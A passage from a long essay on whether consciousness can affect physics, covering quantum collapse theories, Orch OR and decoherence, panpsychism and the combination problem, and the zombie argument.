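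Chalmers and McQueen respond by letting consciousness enter superpositions that are unstable. They borrow a collapse process from the physicist Philip Pearle, which works like two gamblers betting a dollar at a time on a fair coin until one is broke. A gambler who starts with $60 of the $100 at stake wins 60% of the time. Similarly, the shares of two experiences in a superposition fluctuate until only one experience remains, and the chance that a given experience remains is its Born-rule probability. Collapse happens faster the more the two experiences differ. Chalmers and McQueen measure this difference using integrated information theory, which assigns a mathematical structure to each conscious state.

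This avoids the nap problem, but they admit it has a significant drawback. People would often be in slight superpositions of experiences, and nobody knows what that would be like.

The model can at least be tested. According to integrated information theory, even two elements that keep swapping their states are very slightly conscious. A quantum computer might put such a pair into a superposition, and if the superposition lasted, it would refute the combination of integrated information theory and rapid collapse. Chalmers and McQueen think it would be foolhardy to bet against such results. If the combination were refuted, they would fall back on saying that only more complex systems are conscious, or that collapse is slow.

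*Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model* (McQueen, Durham and Müller, 2023; revised March 2026) identifies a further difficulty. If the speed of collapse is to depend only on how much two experiences differ, the equation needs many collapse terms, roughly one for each feature that can distinguish experiences. In the latest version of integrated information theory, one three-element system has 60 relations between such features, and one five-element system has more than 13,000. Nobody could write the equation for a brain, which greatly weakens the claim that the model is easy to test.

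### Collapse as the source of experience

Penrose and Hameroff reverse the direction of causation. In their theory, called orchestrated objective reduction or Orch OR, gravity causes collapse, and collapse produces a moment of experience. Penrose starts from general relativity, in which mass curves spacetime. An object in a superposition of two places puts spacetime into a superposition of two shapes, and he argues that this is unstable. He estimates its lifetime as

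τ = ħ/E

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. A larger difference means a quicker collapse.

Hameroff proposed that this happens in microtubules, hollow tubes about 25 nanometres wide that help cells keep their shape and are made of a protein called tubulin. *Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026) reports that the original theory required about 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins to stay in superposition for 25 milliseconds, to match a brain rhythm of 40 cycles per second. A later version has collapses every 10⁻⁷ seconds, which requires about 10¹⁵ tubulins, or one in ten thousand of those in the brain.

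#### How long superpositions last

Tegmark calculated how long superpositions in the brain could survive in warm tissue. When a nerve cell fires, about a million sodium ions cross a membrane roughly 10 nanometres thick. A cell in a superposition of firing and not firing therefore has a million ions in a superposition of inside and outside. Any water molecule that bounces off one of these ions carries away a record of which side the ion was on, and a single record is enough to make the superposition undetectable. With a million ions to hit, the first collision comes after about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. Tegmark found a time of 10⁻¹³ seconds for an electrical disturbance travelling along a microtubule. Both times are far shorter than the hundredth of a second or more that thought and speech take.

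In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński accept Tegmark's result for nerve cells, since Orch OR does not need nerve cells to be in superposition, but say that his microtubule calculation describes a theory nobody holds. Tegmark assumed that the two superposed states were at least 24 nanometres apart, the width of the tube. In Orch OR, each atomic nucleus is in a superposition of two positions separated by about its own diameter. That distance is some ten million times smaller, and a smaller separation has less effect on the surroundings. They also object that Tegmark's formula makes superpositions last longer at higher temperatures, the opposite of what experimenters find. Their corrected calculation gives a superposition lifetime of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, which they say ordered water and a gel-like state of the cell's interior might extend to a tenth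 of a second.

*Quantum Models of Mind*, a 2004 recalculation, used Hagan and colleagues' electrical description of tubulin but kept distances close to Tegmark's, and found a decoherence time of 10⁻¹⁰ seconds.

| Superposition | Source | Estimated lifetime (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Nerve cell firing and not firing | Tegmark | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Microtubule disturbance in two places | Tegmark | 10⁻¹³ |
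| Microtubule, with tubulin as an electric dipole | *Quantum Models of Mind* | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Tubulin with nuclei slightly displaced | Hagan and colleagues | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| The same, with ordered water and gel | Hagan and colleagues | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

Only the last row reaches the 25 milliseconds of the original theory. Faster collapses do not obviously help, because they need more tubulins. By Ma and Wang's figures, a single tubulin would take years to collapse under gravity, and doubling the number of tubulins halves that time. But if each tubulin is exposed to its surroundings separately, as Tegmark's ions are, doubling the number also halves the time before decoherence, so adding tubulins never makes gravitational collapse happen before decoherence. Orch OR needs shielding that protects a huge number of tubulins together.

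Recent work has not settled whether such shielding exists. *Finite-Memory Extension of Tegmark's Decoherence Bound in Biological Media* (2026) drops Tegmark's assumption that the effects of each disturbance on the surroundings vanish instantly. The change makes no difference for nerve cells, because these effects last at most about 10⁻¹³ seconds in the surrounding water. If they last much longer around microtubules, superpositions there could outlast Tegmark's limit, though this would not show that the brain uses them. *On the Potential of Microtubules for Scalable Quantum Computation* (2025) argues that electrical forces between tubulins provide the shielding. Gravity is negligible in that model, so even if the model is correct, it does not support Penrose's kind of collapse.

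There is also some laboratory evidence. Ma and Wang describe experiments in which energy from absorbed light travelled about 6.6 nanometres along isolated microtubules, possibly by a quantum route, and persisted for around 10⁻⁸ seconds. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* reports that two anaesthetics shortened the distance to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometres. But a tubulin unit is 8 nanometres long, so the energy travelled less than the length of one, whereas Orch OR needs billions of them to act together.

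#### The search at Gran Sasso

In *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021) tested gravity-related collapse without studying brains. The physicist Lajos Diósi had independently found essentially the same lifetime formula as Penrose, and also supplied an equation for how the collapse happens. In Diósi's equation, random collapses constantly jostle every particle, which makes charged particles give off radiation. The team looked for this radiation with a germanium detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, where the rock blocks nearly all cosmic rays.

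The predicted amount of radiation depends on a length, R₀, over which the theory spreads out the mass of each nucleus. The smaller R₀ is, the more radiation there should be. Following Penrose's reasoning, R₀ would be the distance over which a nucleus in the crystal vibrates, about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres. With that value, the team's formula predicts roughly 140,000 events in the 62 days of the experiment. The team recorded 576, and known radioactivity accounted for about 506 of them. They concluded that R₀ must be at least eleven times larger than that distance.

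Some of the same physicists, including Diósi, have since complained that people overstate this result. *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) explains that the experiment ruled out Diósi's equation combined with Penrose's choice of R₀. It did not test Penrose's lifetime formula, which predicts no radiation by itself. But data from XENONnT, a dark-matter detector filled with liquid xenon, have tightened the limit on Diósi's equation, requiring R₀ to be above 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about eight times the Gran Sasso limit.

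Orch OR's collapse times assume compact nuclei a few femtometres across (a femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ metres). If a defender adopts Diósi's equation, the XENONnT limit requires treating each nucleus as spread over a region about 100,000 times wider. Shifting the nucleus by a few femtometres then hardly changes the distribution of mass, so collapse would take, by a rough estimate, more than a trillion times longer, which is far too long for thought. A defender who rejects Diósi's equation avoids this result but has no equation to replace it.

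#### Anaesthetised rats

Hameroff holds that anaesthetic gases cause unconsciousness by disrupting quantum processes in microtubules. If so, a drug that stabilises microtubules might delay the gases' effect. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, gave eight male rats one such drug and timed how long they took to stop righting themselves when turned on their backs under the gas isoflurane. The experimenters timing the rats did not know which injections contained the drug. After treatment the rats took 69 seconds longer on average (p = 0.0016), and seven of the eight showed a delay.

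Every rat had its untreated sessions first, so the delay could partly reflect growing tolerance to the gas. The team estimated that tolerance could explain at most about 40 of the 69 seconds. But without eight outlying measurements, the 95% confidence interval for the delay ran from 13 to 43 seconds, and 40 seconds of tolerance could account for nearly all of that. In four other rats that never received the drug, the time also rose by 69 seconds between early and late sessions, though over a longer period.

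Later studies had similar results to the first. Ma and Wang report that a mouse study with other microtubule drugs broadly replicated the effect. *Conscious active inference II*, a 2025 paper from the laboratory that ran the rat study, cites slight resistance to anaesthesia in surgical patients who had taken microtubule-stabilising chemotherapy. The drugs may well interact with anaesthetics, which would make microtubules relevant to anaesthesia. But quantum physics need not be the reason, because microtubules also carry supplies around nerve cells and influence how the cells fire.

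### Mind as a bias on the outcomes

A mind could also affect behaviour by changing the odds. Carroll writes the Born rule as p(a) = |ψ|², where ψ is the amplitude for outcome *a*, and imagines replacing it with

p(a) = f(ψ, M)

where M stands for some mental aspect of the situation. He calls this a wild modification of physics and not a loophole in it. Like his mind-dependent electron charge, the new rule would need exact equations.

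Suppose the Born rule gives a certain synapse a 0.3 probability of releasing neurotransmitter when an impulse arrives. In 1,000 impulses under the same physical conditions, we would expect about 300 releases, with a standard deviation of about 14. If the person's wish to speak raised the probability to 0.4, we would expect about 400, far more than chance would plausibly produce. Establishing a rise to 0.31 would take about 52,000 impulses by the standard used earlier for the ion channel. The claim is therefore testable in principle, though keeping the conditions equal would be as difficult as it was for the ion channel.

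A defender might reply that the mind chooses each release while keeping the total at 300 in 1,000. Whether this works depends on what the choices correlate with. Suppose the person wants to speak on half of the occasions, and the synapse releases with probability 0.5 on those and 0.1 on the rest. The overall frequency is still 0.3, but an experimenter who sorted the trials by what the person wanted would see the two rates.

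The mind might instead coordinate several synapses. If ten synapses release independently, each with probability 0.3, all ten will release together about six times in a million. A mind could make them all release together 30% of the time without changing the frequency at any one synapse. But the Born rule also gives probabilities for combinations of outcomes, and a 30% rate of joint release would violate it by a factor of about 50,000.

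To be completely undetectable, the mind's choices must therefore match the Born rule in every combination and however an experimenter sorts the trials. The choices are then unrelated to what the person wants, beyond what the brain's physical state already makes likely. The mind might still actually cause each release, much as experiences do in Saad's delegatory dualism, but chance would produce the same pattern of behaviour. Such a mind is also compatible with the version of causal closure on which physical causes need only fix the probabilities. If a mind intervened just once, in a brain state that never recurred, there would be no frequency to check against the Born rule, and so nobody could have evidence of the intervention.

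Chalmers and McQueen face this objection too, because in their main model consciousness collapses quantum states with ordinary Born-rule probabilities. They concede that its role is then to produce random outcomes, and that some other trigger for collapse would have led to equally intelligent behaviour. They reply that consciousness would still cause the behaviour, and may be the reason people behave in one definite way at all. They also consider a version in which experiences of choosing make intelligent actions more likely than the Born rule predicts. They don't find this version attractive, but they think current evidence doesn't rule it out.

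Laboratory tests of the Born rule do not rule out a role for mind in quantum measurement. Many use the fact that squaring a sum produces only squares of single terms and products of pairs. The square of *a* + *b* + *c* contains *ab*, *bc* and *ac*, but not *abc*. The pattern light makes through three slits should therefore follow exactly from the patterns for one slit and for two. *Interference in Quantum Mechanics* (2025) describes an experiment that opened the slits in every combination. Any extra three-slit effect was less than a hundredth of the ordinary two-slit effect for single photons, and less than a thousandth for weak laser light.

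Physicists are extending such tests to matter. *Testing Born's rule via photoionization of helium* (2025) describes a version using electrons that light knocks out of helium atoms. *Proposal for a Bose-Einstein condensate based test of Born's rule* (2024) describes one using a cloud of ultracold atoms, but notes that a three-path effect in the cloud would not by itself refute the rule, because interactions between the atoms can also produce one.

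These experiments support the Born rule for light and atoms, but none of them involves synapses or anyone's wishes. Their results are therefore consistent with any function f that reduces to |ψ|² wherever M is absent. In *Quanta and Qualia*, Kent calls for more quantum experiments with conscious observers as part of the system.

Even a positive result would not solve the hard problem. Ma and Wang object that Orch OR has no rule specifying which collapses in microtubules would go with the experience of red. Chalmers and McQueen acknowledge that they are explaining what consciousness does, not why it exists. Carroll points out that whatever makes a wave function collapse, the result is another wave function. Before the collapse, the wave function describes tubulins in two arrangements at once, and afterwards it describes them in one. Anyone who thinks the first physical description leaves out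 experience has the same reason to think the second does.

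## Whether particles could have mental properties

Panpsychists don't need collapse or anything else to produce experience from matter that has none, because they think even an electron has a little experience of its own. Hossenfelder thinks particle physicists have already refuted this. Her argument in Nautilus runs as follows:

1. A conscious particle must be able to change, because "It's hard to have an inner life with only one thought."
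2. A particle whose inner state can change comes in more variants than the Standard Model lists.
3. Collisions produce every possible variant, even if nobody can tell the variants apart, so extra variants would mean extra particles.
4. Experiments find the numbers of particles that the Standard Model predicts, with no excess.
5. So particles are not conscious.

Physicists distinguish particles by a short list of properties called quantum numbers. An electron, for example, always has a charge of −1, and its spin along any chosen direction is either +½ or −½. A changeable mental state would add another property to this list.

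Hossenfelder doesn't conclude that brains are unconscious too. The Nautilus article first appeared on her blog in January 2019, where a reader objected that brains consist of nothing but particles. She answered that a large collection of particles can have properties that single particles lack, such as electrical conductivity.

### Why an unseen label would show up

Variants that nobody can tell apart can still affect an experiment, and quarks are an example. When an electron and a positron collide, they sometimes produce a quark and an antiquark, and sometimes a muon and an antimuon. In the simplest calculation, the ratio of the first rate to the second is the sum of the squares of the quarks' charges. At energies of two to three billion electronvolts, three kinds of quark can appear, with charges of ⅔, −⅓ and −⅓. The squares add up to ⅔, but the measured ratio is a little over 2.

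The ratio is about three times larger because each kind of quark comes in three variants, which physicists call colours. Nobody has ever isolated a quark and measured its colour, but the colours still triple the rate because each is a separate way for the collision to end, and the probabilities of separate outcomes add.

Carroll imagines electrons that can be "happy" or "sad" as well as having spin. Such a label would also change the structure of atoms. Electrons in an atom obey the exclusion principle, which says that no two of them can be in exactly the same state. If one electron is in state *a* and another in state *b*, quantum mechanics requires the pair to have a combined state of the form

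a(1)b(2) − b(1)a(2)

where the numbers label the electrons. If *a* and *b* are identical, the two terms cancel and no such pair can exist. The lowest level of an atom allows only one pattern of motion around the nucleus, but an electron there can have either spin, so the level holds two electrons. If each electron could also be happy or sad, independently of its spin, the level would hold four.

| | Real electrons | Electrons that can also be happy or sad |
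|---|---|---|
| Lowest level holds | 2 | 4 |
| Second level holds | 8 | 16 |
| First two inert elements | helium (2 electrons), neon (10) | beryllium (4), calcium (20) |
| Sodium's 11 electrons, by level | 2, 8, 1 | 4, 7 |

Real sodium easily loses the single electron in its third level, leaving the ion that takes part in nerve impulses. With the extra label, that electron would share the second level with six others, and sodium would be a different sort of element. The label would also change lithium, whose third electron is in the second level and takes 5.4 eV to remove. If that electron could fit into the lowest level, removing it would take over 30 eV by a rough estimate.

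All of this would hold even if no instrument could detect the label, because electrons exclude one another only when they are alike in every respect, and a happy electron would differ from a sad one.

If all the electrons in ordinary matter happened to be happy, atoms would look normal only as long as no electron's mood changed. If moods could change, lithium's third electron would eventually turn sad and drop into the lowest level, giving off ultraviolet light. Collisions would also create sad electrons as often as happy ones, because photons interact with an electron's charge regardless of its mood.

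Carroll points out that the extra label would also affect quantum fluctuations. For example, short-lived pairs of electrons and positrons contribute about half a percent of the small excess in the muon's magnetism. If electrons came in two moods, that contribution would double. The measured and predicted values of the excess agree to better than one part in a million, so physicists would have noticed the difference.

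### Three ways to hide new states

Hossenfelder considers three ways to add to the Standard Model without contradicting experiments. Two of them are to propose new particles that are too heavy for accelerators to produce or that interact too weakly for detectors to register. As in Carroll's argument, such particles would be too rare or too elusive to affect a brain. In any case, panpsychists attribute consciousness to the familiar electron. Electrons are easy to make and interact readily with light, so extra variants would be easy to make too.

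The third way is to suppose that the electron has smaller parts, bound so tightly that no accelerator has separated them. This would allow an electron to have inner states, because its parts could be arranged differently. (A reader of Hossenfelder's blog pointed out that mice think, though nobody would expect to learn this by smashing two mice together. But a mouse's thoughts are presumably different arrangements of its known particles, so they add no new variants of those particles.)

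Hossenfelder replies that consciousness hidden in this way takes a lot of energy to reach, so a brain could not use it. Collisions at about 10¹¹ eV have not revealed any inner states of the electron, while a chemical reaction in a nerve cell supplies at most a few electronvolts. Every electron in a brain would therefore stay in its lowest inner state. Similarly, a hydrogen atom needs 10.2 eV to reach its first excited state, so at body temperature it is almost always in its lowest state.

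### What the counting rules out

The evidence rules out a mental state of a known particle if that state can take more than one value, can vary while the particle's known properties stay the same, and behaves as an ordinary quantum degree of freedom. It does not rule out every kind of conscious particle.

A mental state that never varies would not add to the number of states a particle can have. Carroll accepts that every electron might be permanently happy, but says the happiness would make no difference to how electrons behave. Whether an unchanging mental nature could still help explain behaviour is a separate question, closely tied to the dispute over zombies. Carroll also considers mental states that are unlike physical degrees of freedom, which would avoid the conflict with experiment, but nobody has explained what they would be like.

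A mental state could also be identical with a property that physicists already count. If spin were a form of experience, an electron's experience might change whenever its spin flipped, and there would still be only two variants. So even if Hossenfelder is right that a conscious particle must be able to change, it need not have any extra states. She made much the same point as a joke, saying that if one renamed thought "spin", electrons could perhaps have two thoughts, but Russellian monists take the idea seriously.

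### What charge does and what it is

Russellian monism goes back to Russell's *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) and the astronomer Arthur Eddington's *The Nature of the Physical World* (1928). Physicists measure an object's mass by how strongly it resists acceleration or attracts other masses, and a particle's charge by what it attracts and repels. Russell argued that such measurements reveal the structure of the physical world but not the nature of whatever has that structure. Eddington suggested that its nature is mental. Galen Strawson, Chalmers and Goff have since developed the idea, though Feser (2022) notes in *Problems for Goff's panpsychism* that Russell himself was not a panpsychist.

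Goff (2024), in *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness?*, distinguishes two claims. The negative claim is that physicists leave out what mass, spin and charge are, and the positive claim is that these properties are forms of experience. Some philosophers accept only the negative claim.

Goff compares physics to playing chess without knowing what the pieces are made of. In *Is Panpsychism Inconsistent with Physics?* he compares it to an economic model with a symbol for labour. The symbol refers to people's working lives even though it leaves out almost everything about them, so those lives aren't something extra that the economist forgot to include. In the same way, he thinks the physicist's word "charge" already refers to a form of experience.

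### Goff's answers to Hossenfelder and Carroll

Goff replied in the comments on Hossenfelder's blog that she had attacked a view that gives electrons consciousness in addition to spin and charge, whereas he thinks spin and charge are themselves forms of consciousness. Hossenfelder called this verbal gymnastics. She argued that if "consciousness" is just another name for spin, the result is ordinary particle physics, and if it means anything more, the collision data refute it. She later told another reader that calling particles conscious would be silly if it had no consequences, but that she had no objection to it.

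They therefore agree that collision data do not refute a form of panpsychism in which particles have only the properties physicists already know. Roelofs describes this form as interpreting physics without adding to it.

Hossenfelder also told Goff that experiments show particles to be featureless, with no inner nature. Experiments do show that electrons have no additional variable features of the ordinary quantum kind, but they can't show that charge, which electrons do have, is not a form of experience. According to the Blog of the APA's *Do Philosophers Feel Bad For You?* (2023), Hossenfelder argued in a later Twitter exchange with Goff that physics is just a way of making predictions, and that physicists don't need to say anything more about the existence of electrons. If physicists only make predictions, it is hard to see how they could know that electrons have no inner nature.

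Carroll objects that charge is a poor model for consciousness because an elementary particle's charge never changes, while conscious states do. In *Putting Consciousness First*, Goff replies that human experience keeps changing because processes in the brain keep changing, and that the idea of a very simple mind with unchanging experience is coherent. This reply also answers the first step of Hossenfelder's argument. Such a mind is hard to imagine, but collision data cannot show whether experience requires change.

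### Does matter need an inner nature?

Some philosophers reject the distinction between what a property does and what it is. On their view, which Goff calls pan-dispositionalism, anyone who knew everything mass does would know everything about mass, and physics would leave no gap for experience to fill.

According to an argument that goes back to Russell, this view is circular. Mass is resistance to being accelerated by a force, and a force is whatever accelerates a mass. If every property consists only in its effects on other properties, we never find out what any of them is.

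The circularity may be harmless. In a family tree without names, we can often identify a person by their relations alone, for example as the only one with three children and no siblings. Perhaps mass is similarly whatever occupies a certain position in the network of causes. Russellian monists would answer that something must still stand in those relations, just as a family tree needs people. Goff says only that even if pan-dispositionalism is coherent, so is Russellian panpsychism, and that we should choose between them by asking which explains more.

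Even if matter needs an inner nature, nothing in physics suggests that this nature is experience. Goff appeals to simplicity instead. *On the Mind-Body Problem* (Goff and Sobrado, 2026), a published interview, discusses whether something might be more basic than both mind and matter. Goff answers that we know consciousness exists because we are conscious, and that we should not believe in further ingredients that explain nothing.

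But we have first-hand knowledge only of the experiences of creatures with brains, so extending experience to electrons is a very long extrapolation. In *Do Electrons Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Goff tries to make it less abrupt by suggesting that experience might fade gradually from humans through insects and bacteria to electrons, without ever disappearing. Experience could also fade gradually and reach zero somewhere along the way, so his suggestion makes the extrapolation easier to picture but not much more likely to be correct.

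### Does the identity explain anything?

Identifying one thing with another can explain a lot. When James Clerk Maxwell identified light with electromagnetic waves in the 1860s, he could calculate its speed from electrical and magnetic measurements. Identifying charge with experience has had no comparable result. Nobody has said what experience a charge of −1 is, or how it differs from the experience identified with an up quark's charge of +⅔.

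Goff doesn't expect results of that kind. He argues in the interview with Sobrado that physics describes only a mathematical structure, and that enough simple conscious things, interacting in the right ways, would have that structure. When Sobrado asks for a mechanism, Goff replies that he doesn't see what more is needed. He may be right, but unconscious things that interacted in the same ways would have the same structure. So panpsychism's fit with physics gives us no reason to prefer it to a view on which electrons feel nothing.

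Brette, in *Notes on consciousness. (X) Why I am not a panpsychist*, argues that panpsychists repeat the mistake they find in materialism. Neither a list of odour molecules nor a law saying that the universe consists of consciousness conveys the taste of coriander. Brette also complains that Goff never explains what a subject of experience is, or why some experiences are bad. An organism has to keep itself alive, so we can say what is bad for it, but nothing similar seems to apply to an atom.

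The point about coriander is a little unfair, since a theory could explain why tastes exist without giving its readers the taste. The complaint about subjects is harder to answer. Panpsychists attribute experience to electrons in order to explain experience in people, so they need to show how the experience of electrons leads to the experience of a person.

### The combination problem

If every particle in a brain has a tiny experience, that might just amount to 10²⁷ tiny experiences, with nobody who has the headache. Philosophers call this the combination problem. Gambini (2025), in *Quantum panprotopsychism and a consciousness-centered universe*, reports that Chalmers divides it into three:

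- **Subjects.** How do many tiny subjects make one person?
- **Qualities.** How do simple experiences yield such varied ones as red, pain and the taste of mint?
- **Structure.** Why does a visual scene seem smooth and orderly, when the brain's activity consists of separate particles and cells?

Goff describes a version of the zombie argument that applies to panpsychists. We can imagine a creature physically identical to a person, in which every particle has experience but the creature as a whole has none. If imagining ordinary zombies counts against physicalism, imagining this creature should count against any panpsychism on which the experiences of particles are enough to make up a mind. Goff replies that the gap between a particle's experience and a person's is less severe than the gap between matter and experience, because both the particle and the person have experience. That may help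 explain where the qualities of a person's experience come from, but it does little to explain how a single subject could form from many.

A panpsychist could instead propose a law of nature under which a new mind arises whenever particles form a suitable brain. But if the known laws already fix what the brain does, the exclusion argument applies again, because there seems to be nothing left for the new mind to cause. A dualist could propose a similar law without claiming that electrons are conscious. Goff answers that panpsychism would still be simpler, since all its basic properties would be of one kind.

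Roelofs prefers to do without such laws and thinks a complete account of the smallest things and their relations would determine everything else. Intermediate cases run gradually from a brain to a rock, and Roelofs finds no point among them where something fundamental could appear. Roelofs therefore concludes that everything made of conscious parts is conscious, including socks, though most panpsychists deny this. *Combining Minds*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Roelofs's book on the problem, describes bizarreness as panpsychism's biggest apparent drawback.

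### Goff's changes of view

Goff has changed his mind about how human consciousness relates to consciousness elsewhere in nature. Kastrup (2020) reports in *On changes of mind* that Goff's 2017 book defended *cosmopsychism*, the view that the universe as a whole is the basic conscious thing, and that *Galileo's Error* favoured the view that human minds are built from conscious particles. Yet in comments on his blog in early 2019, Goff said he was more attracted to a view on which human minds strongly emerge from particles, and that it was early days. By 2021, according to Closer To Truth's *Goff's Panpsychism*, he was proposing a hybrid in which subjects are strongly emergent but their experiences are not.

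His 2024 paper develops this hybrid, starting from the universe as a whole. In it, the fundamental quantum fields, which fill all of space, are in themselves the universe's immensely complicated experience. When part of the universe reaches the right physical state, as a brain does, a new subject appears and takes over some of the experience in that region. Goff compares this to a witch who gives her headaches to a passer-by, who then feels the very same pain.

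The theory needs one law to determine where new subjects appear and another for which aspects of the universe's experience they take over. Goff illustrates both laws with integrated information theory. That theory doesn't allow a conscious whole to contain a conscious part, so he modifies it so that the universe and a person can both be conscious.

Goff starts from the universe because of the problem of structure. If the brain states for six experiences, such as an itch and a buzzing sound, happened to form a circle, that would not make the person experience a circle. Similarly, he argues, collecting the experiences of separate particles would not produce an experience of how the particles are related. In his view, the universe's experience already includes those relations, so a new subject can inherit them.

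In this theory the laws of physics stay the same, because experiences pass to a new subject but keep the same effects. But like Saad's delegatory dualism, the theory needs fundamental laws that make no difference to how any particle moves. Goff considers the objection that he designed the theory to keep the change hidden. He answers that it is hidden only from outside observers, since the new subject has the experience.

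In the 2026 interview, Goff still describes the combination problem as a challenge. He returns to the idea of conscious particles for the sake of discussion, and he suggests that a mind might be a kind of container for experiences.

Gambini offers a solution from quantum mechanics. Two entangled electrons can have a total spin of exactly zero even though neither has a definite spin of its own. Gambini proposes that two very simple subjects likewise lose their separate identities and merge into one when they become entangled. The number of independent quantities needed to describe *n* entangled spins grows as 2ⁿ (about a thousand for ten spins), which allows for complex experiences.

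Gambini accepts that the case depends on finding robust entanglement linked to the firing of nerve cells, perhaps in the phosphate molecules that Fisher proposed. Decoherence raises a further difficulty, because it happens when a system becomes entangled with its surroundings. If entanglement merges subjects, a molecule in the brain that bumps into the surrounding water should merge with the water, and before long with the air in the room. To keep one person's mind separate from everything else, Gambini needs the same kind of shielding that Penrose and Hameroff need in microtubules.

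## Zombies and whether experience must affect behaviour

Goff's theory of a conscious universe and epiphenomenalism differ greatly, but both take the second of Carroll's two options, in which behaviour stays the same and experience is something physics does not describe. No experiment could then detect this addition to physics, so their defenders need some other reason to believe in it, the best known being an argument about zombies.

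A philosophical zombie is physically identical to a conscious person but has no experience. It giggles with puppies, cries over a broken heart and earnestly says that it is conscious, so Carroll warns against picturing it as something like a Vulcan from Star Trek, clever but unemotional. Nobody in the debate thinks zombies exist, or that our laws of nature allow them. The dispute is about whether the idea makes sense, and what follows if it does.

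### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers, in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, writes P for the complete microphysical truth about the universe and Q for some truth about experience, such as that someone is conscious. A zombie world is one where P is true and Q is false. He argues:

1. A zombie world is conceivable.
2. If it is conceivable, it is metaphysically possible, meaning that the world could have been that way, perhaps under different laws of nature.
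3. If it is metaphysically possible, physicalism is false.
4. So physicalism is false.

A claim is "conceivable" in the sense used here only if nobody could rule it out by reasoning alone, however well they reasoned. The claim that a pig is flying meets this standard. The claim that 87 × 93 = 8,081 does not, even though it looks fine at a glance, because careful arithmetic rules it out.

Some physicalists, whom Chalmers calls type-A materialists in *Materialism and the Metaphysics of Modality*, think zombies are like the bad sum. They think someone who fully understood the brain would see that a zombie is a contradiction, just as a biologist sees a contradiction in a lifeless animal that eats, grows and breeds. Chalmers thinks the comparison fails because being alive consists in performing functions like these, while having an experience does not seem to consist in performing any function.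 Type-A materialists reply that this impression is mistaken.

Type-B materialists accept that reasoning alone cannot rule zombies out, but deny that this makes them possible. They draw an analogy with water. Nobody could have worked out by reasoning alone that water is H₂O, so it is conceivable that water is not H₂O. Yet water could not have been anything else, because a liquid made of something else would not have been water. If pain is likewise identical to some brain process, then a brain undergoing that process without pain is conceivable but impossible.

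Chalmers answers that someone who tries to conceive of water without H₂O is really conceiving of a world where a different liquid fills the lakes. That world is possible, and the only mistake is to call the liquid water. He thinks no similar mistake is possible about pain, since anything that feels like pain is pain. Type-B materialists therefore have to accept a necessary link between brains and experience that is unlike the link between water and H₂O. Many of them accept this, which is why the step from conceivability to possibility is the most disputed part of the argument.

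Few people dispute the third premise. Chalmers illustrates it with an image from the philosopher Saul Kripke. If zombies are possible, then God still had to fix the facts about experience after fixing all the physical facts. But Russellian monists can reply that physics describes only what matter does, so people who think they are conceiving of zombies may be conceiving of matter that does the same things but has a different inner nature. If so, even a successful zombie argument would leave a choice between dualism and Russellian monism.

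### The argument in reverse

Frankish (2007), in *The anti-zombie argument*, describes an *anti-zombie*, a creature that is physically identical to one of us and has exactly our experiences, but lives in a universe with nothing non-physical in it. This description seems as coherent as that of a zombie. If conceivability implies possibility, then anti-zombies are possible. In their world, the physical facts guarantee experience without any extra law. Physical facts that guarantee experience in one world guarantee it in every world that shares them, including ours. So consciousness in our world is physical, and zombies are impossible.

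Carroll's shorter version is that if physicalism about consciousness is conceivable, and conceivability implies possibility, then zombies are impossible. He had planned to build his 2021 paper around this reversal, but discovered during editing that Frankish, Katalin Balog, Richard Brown and others had already made similar arguments. In her 1999 paper, Balog imagines a zombie philosopher reciting the argument against physicalism. Physicalism is true in the zombie's world, so the same words lead to a false conclusion. A defender of the argument can answer that "conscious" does not mean quite the same thing when a zombie says it.

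The zombie and anti-zombie arguments cannot both be sound. Frankish compares them to the philosopher Stephen Yablo's puzzle about a god that exists necessarily. We seem able to conceive both that such a god exists and that it does not. But such a god exists in every possible world if it exists in any, so at least one of the two is impossible.

Dualists can say that anti-zombies only seem conceivable, and physicalists can say the same about zombies. Each side's confidence in its starting point depends on what it already thinks about consciousness. Carroll concludes that people will find zombies conceivable exactly when they find physicalist consciousness inconceivable, and Frankish calls the result a stand-off. Neither side can settle the matter through imagination, because picturing a brain along with a feeling of pain does not show whether the brain alone guarantees the pain. Someone who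 pictures a zombie also leaves out almost all of the 10²⁷ particles in its brain, and so would miss any contradiction those details might contain.

### The argument from reports

Suppose the person looking at the rose says, "I am having an experience of red." If the Core Theory is right, a physical account can explain every movement of the tongue that produces those words. A zombie twin looking at the same rose says the same words for the same physical reasons, but its claim is false because it has no experience. So if experience is something beyond the physical that doesn't affect physical events, it appears to play no part in explaining why anyone talks about it.

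Chalmers, in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), calls this the paradox of phenomenal judgment. It comes from four claims:

1. The physical world is causally closed.
2. The physical facts fix our judgments about consciousness. (By "judgment" he means the state of the brain that disposes a person to say and do certain things.)
3. The physical facts do not logically fix consciousness itself.
4. We know that we are conscious.

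The first three claims imply that we can explain our judgments about consciousness without mentioning consciousness, which makes it hard to see how those judgments could amount to knowledge. Chalmers accepts all four and calls this the greatest tension facing a view like his. He describes his own zombie twin, who writes chapter after chapter about consciousness, says he loves deep greens and purples, and worries about a zombie twin of his own.

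He is not much bothered that we can explain the remark "That's red!" without mentioning experience, because the remark is about the rose. He is more troubled that we can explain "I'm having a red sensation now" in the same way. Normally, when people know something, the thing they know helps to explain why they believe it. For example, astronomers believe in stars partly because there are stars. We can explain belief in flying saucers without supposing that any exist, which is a reason to distrust that belief.

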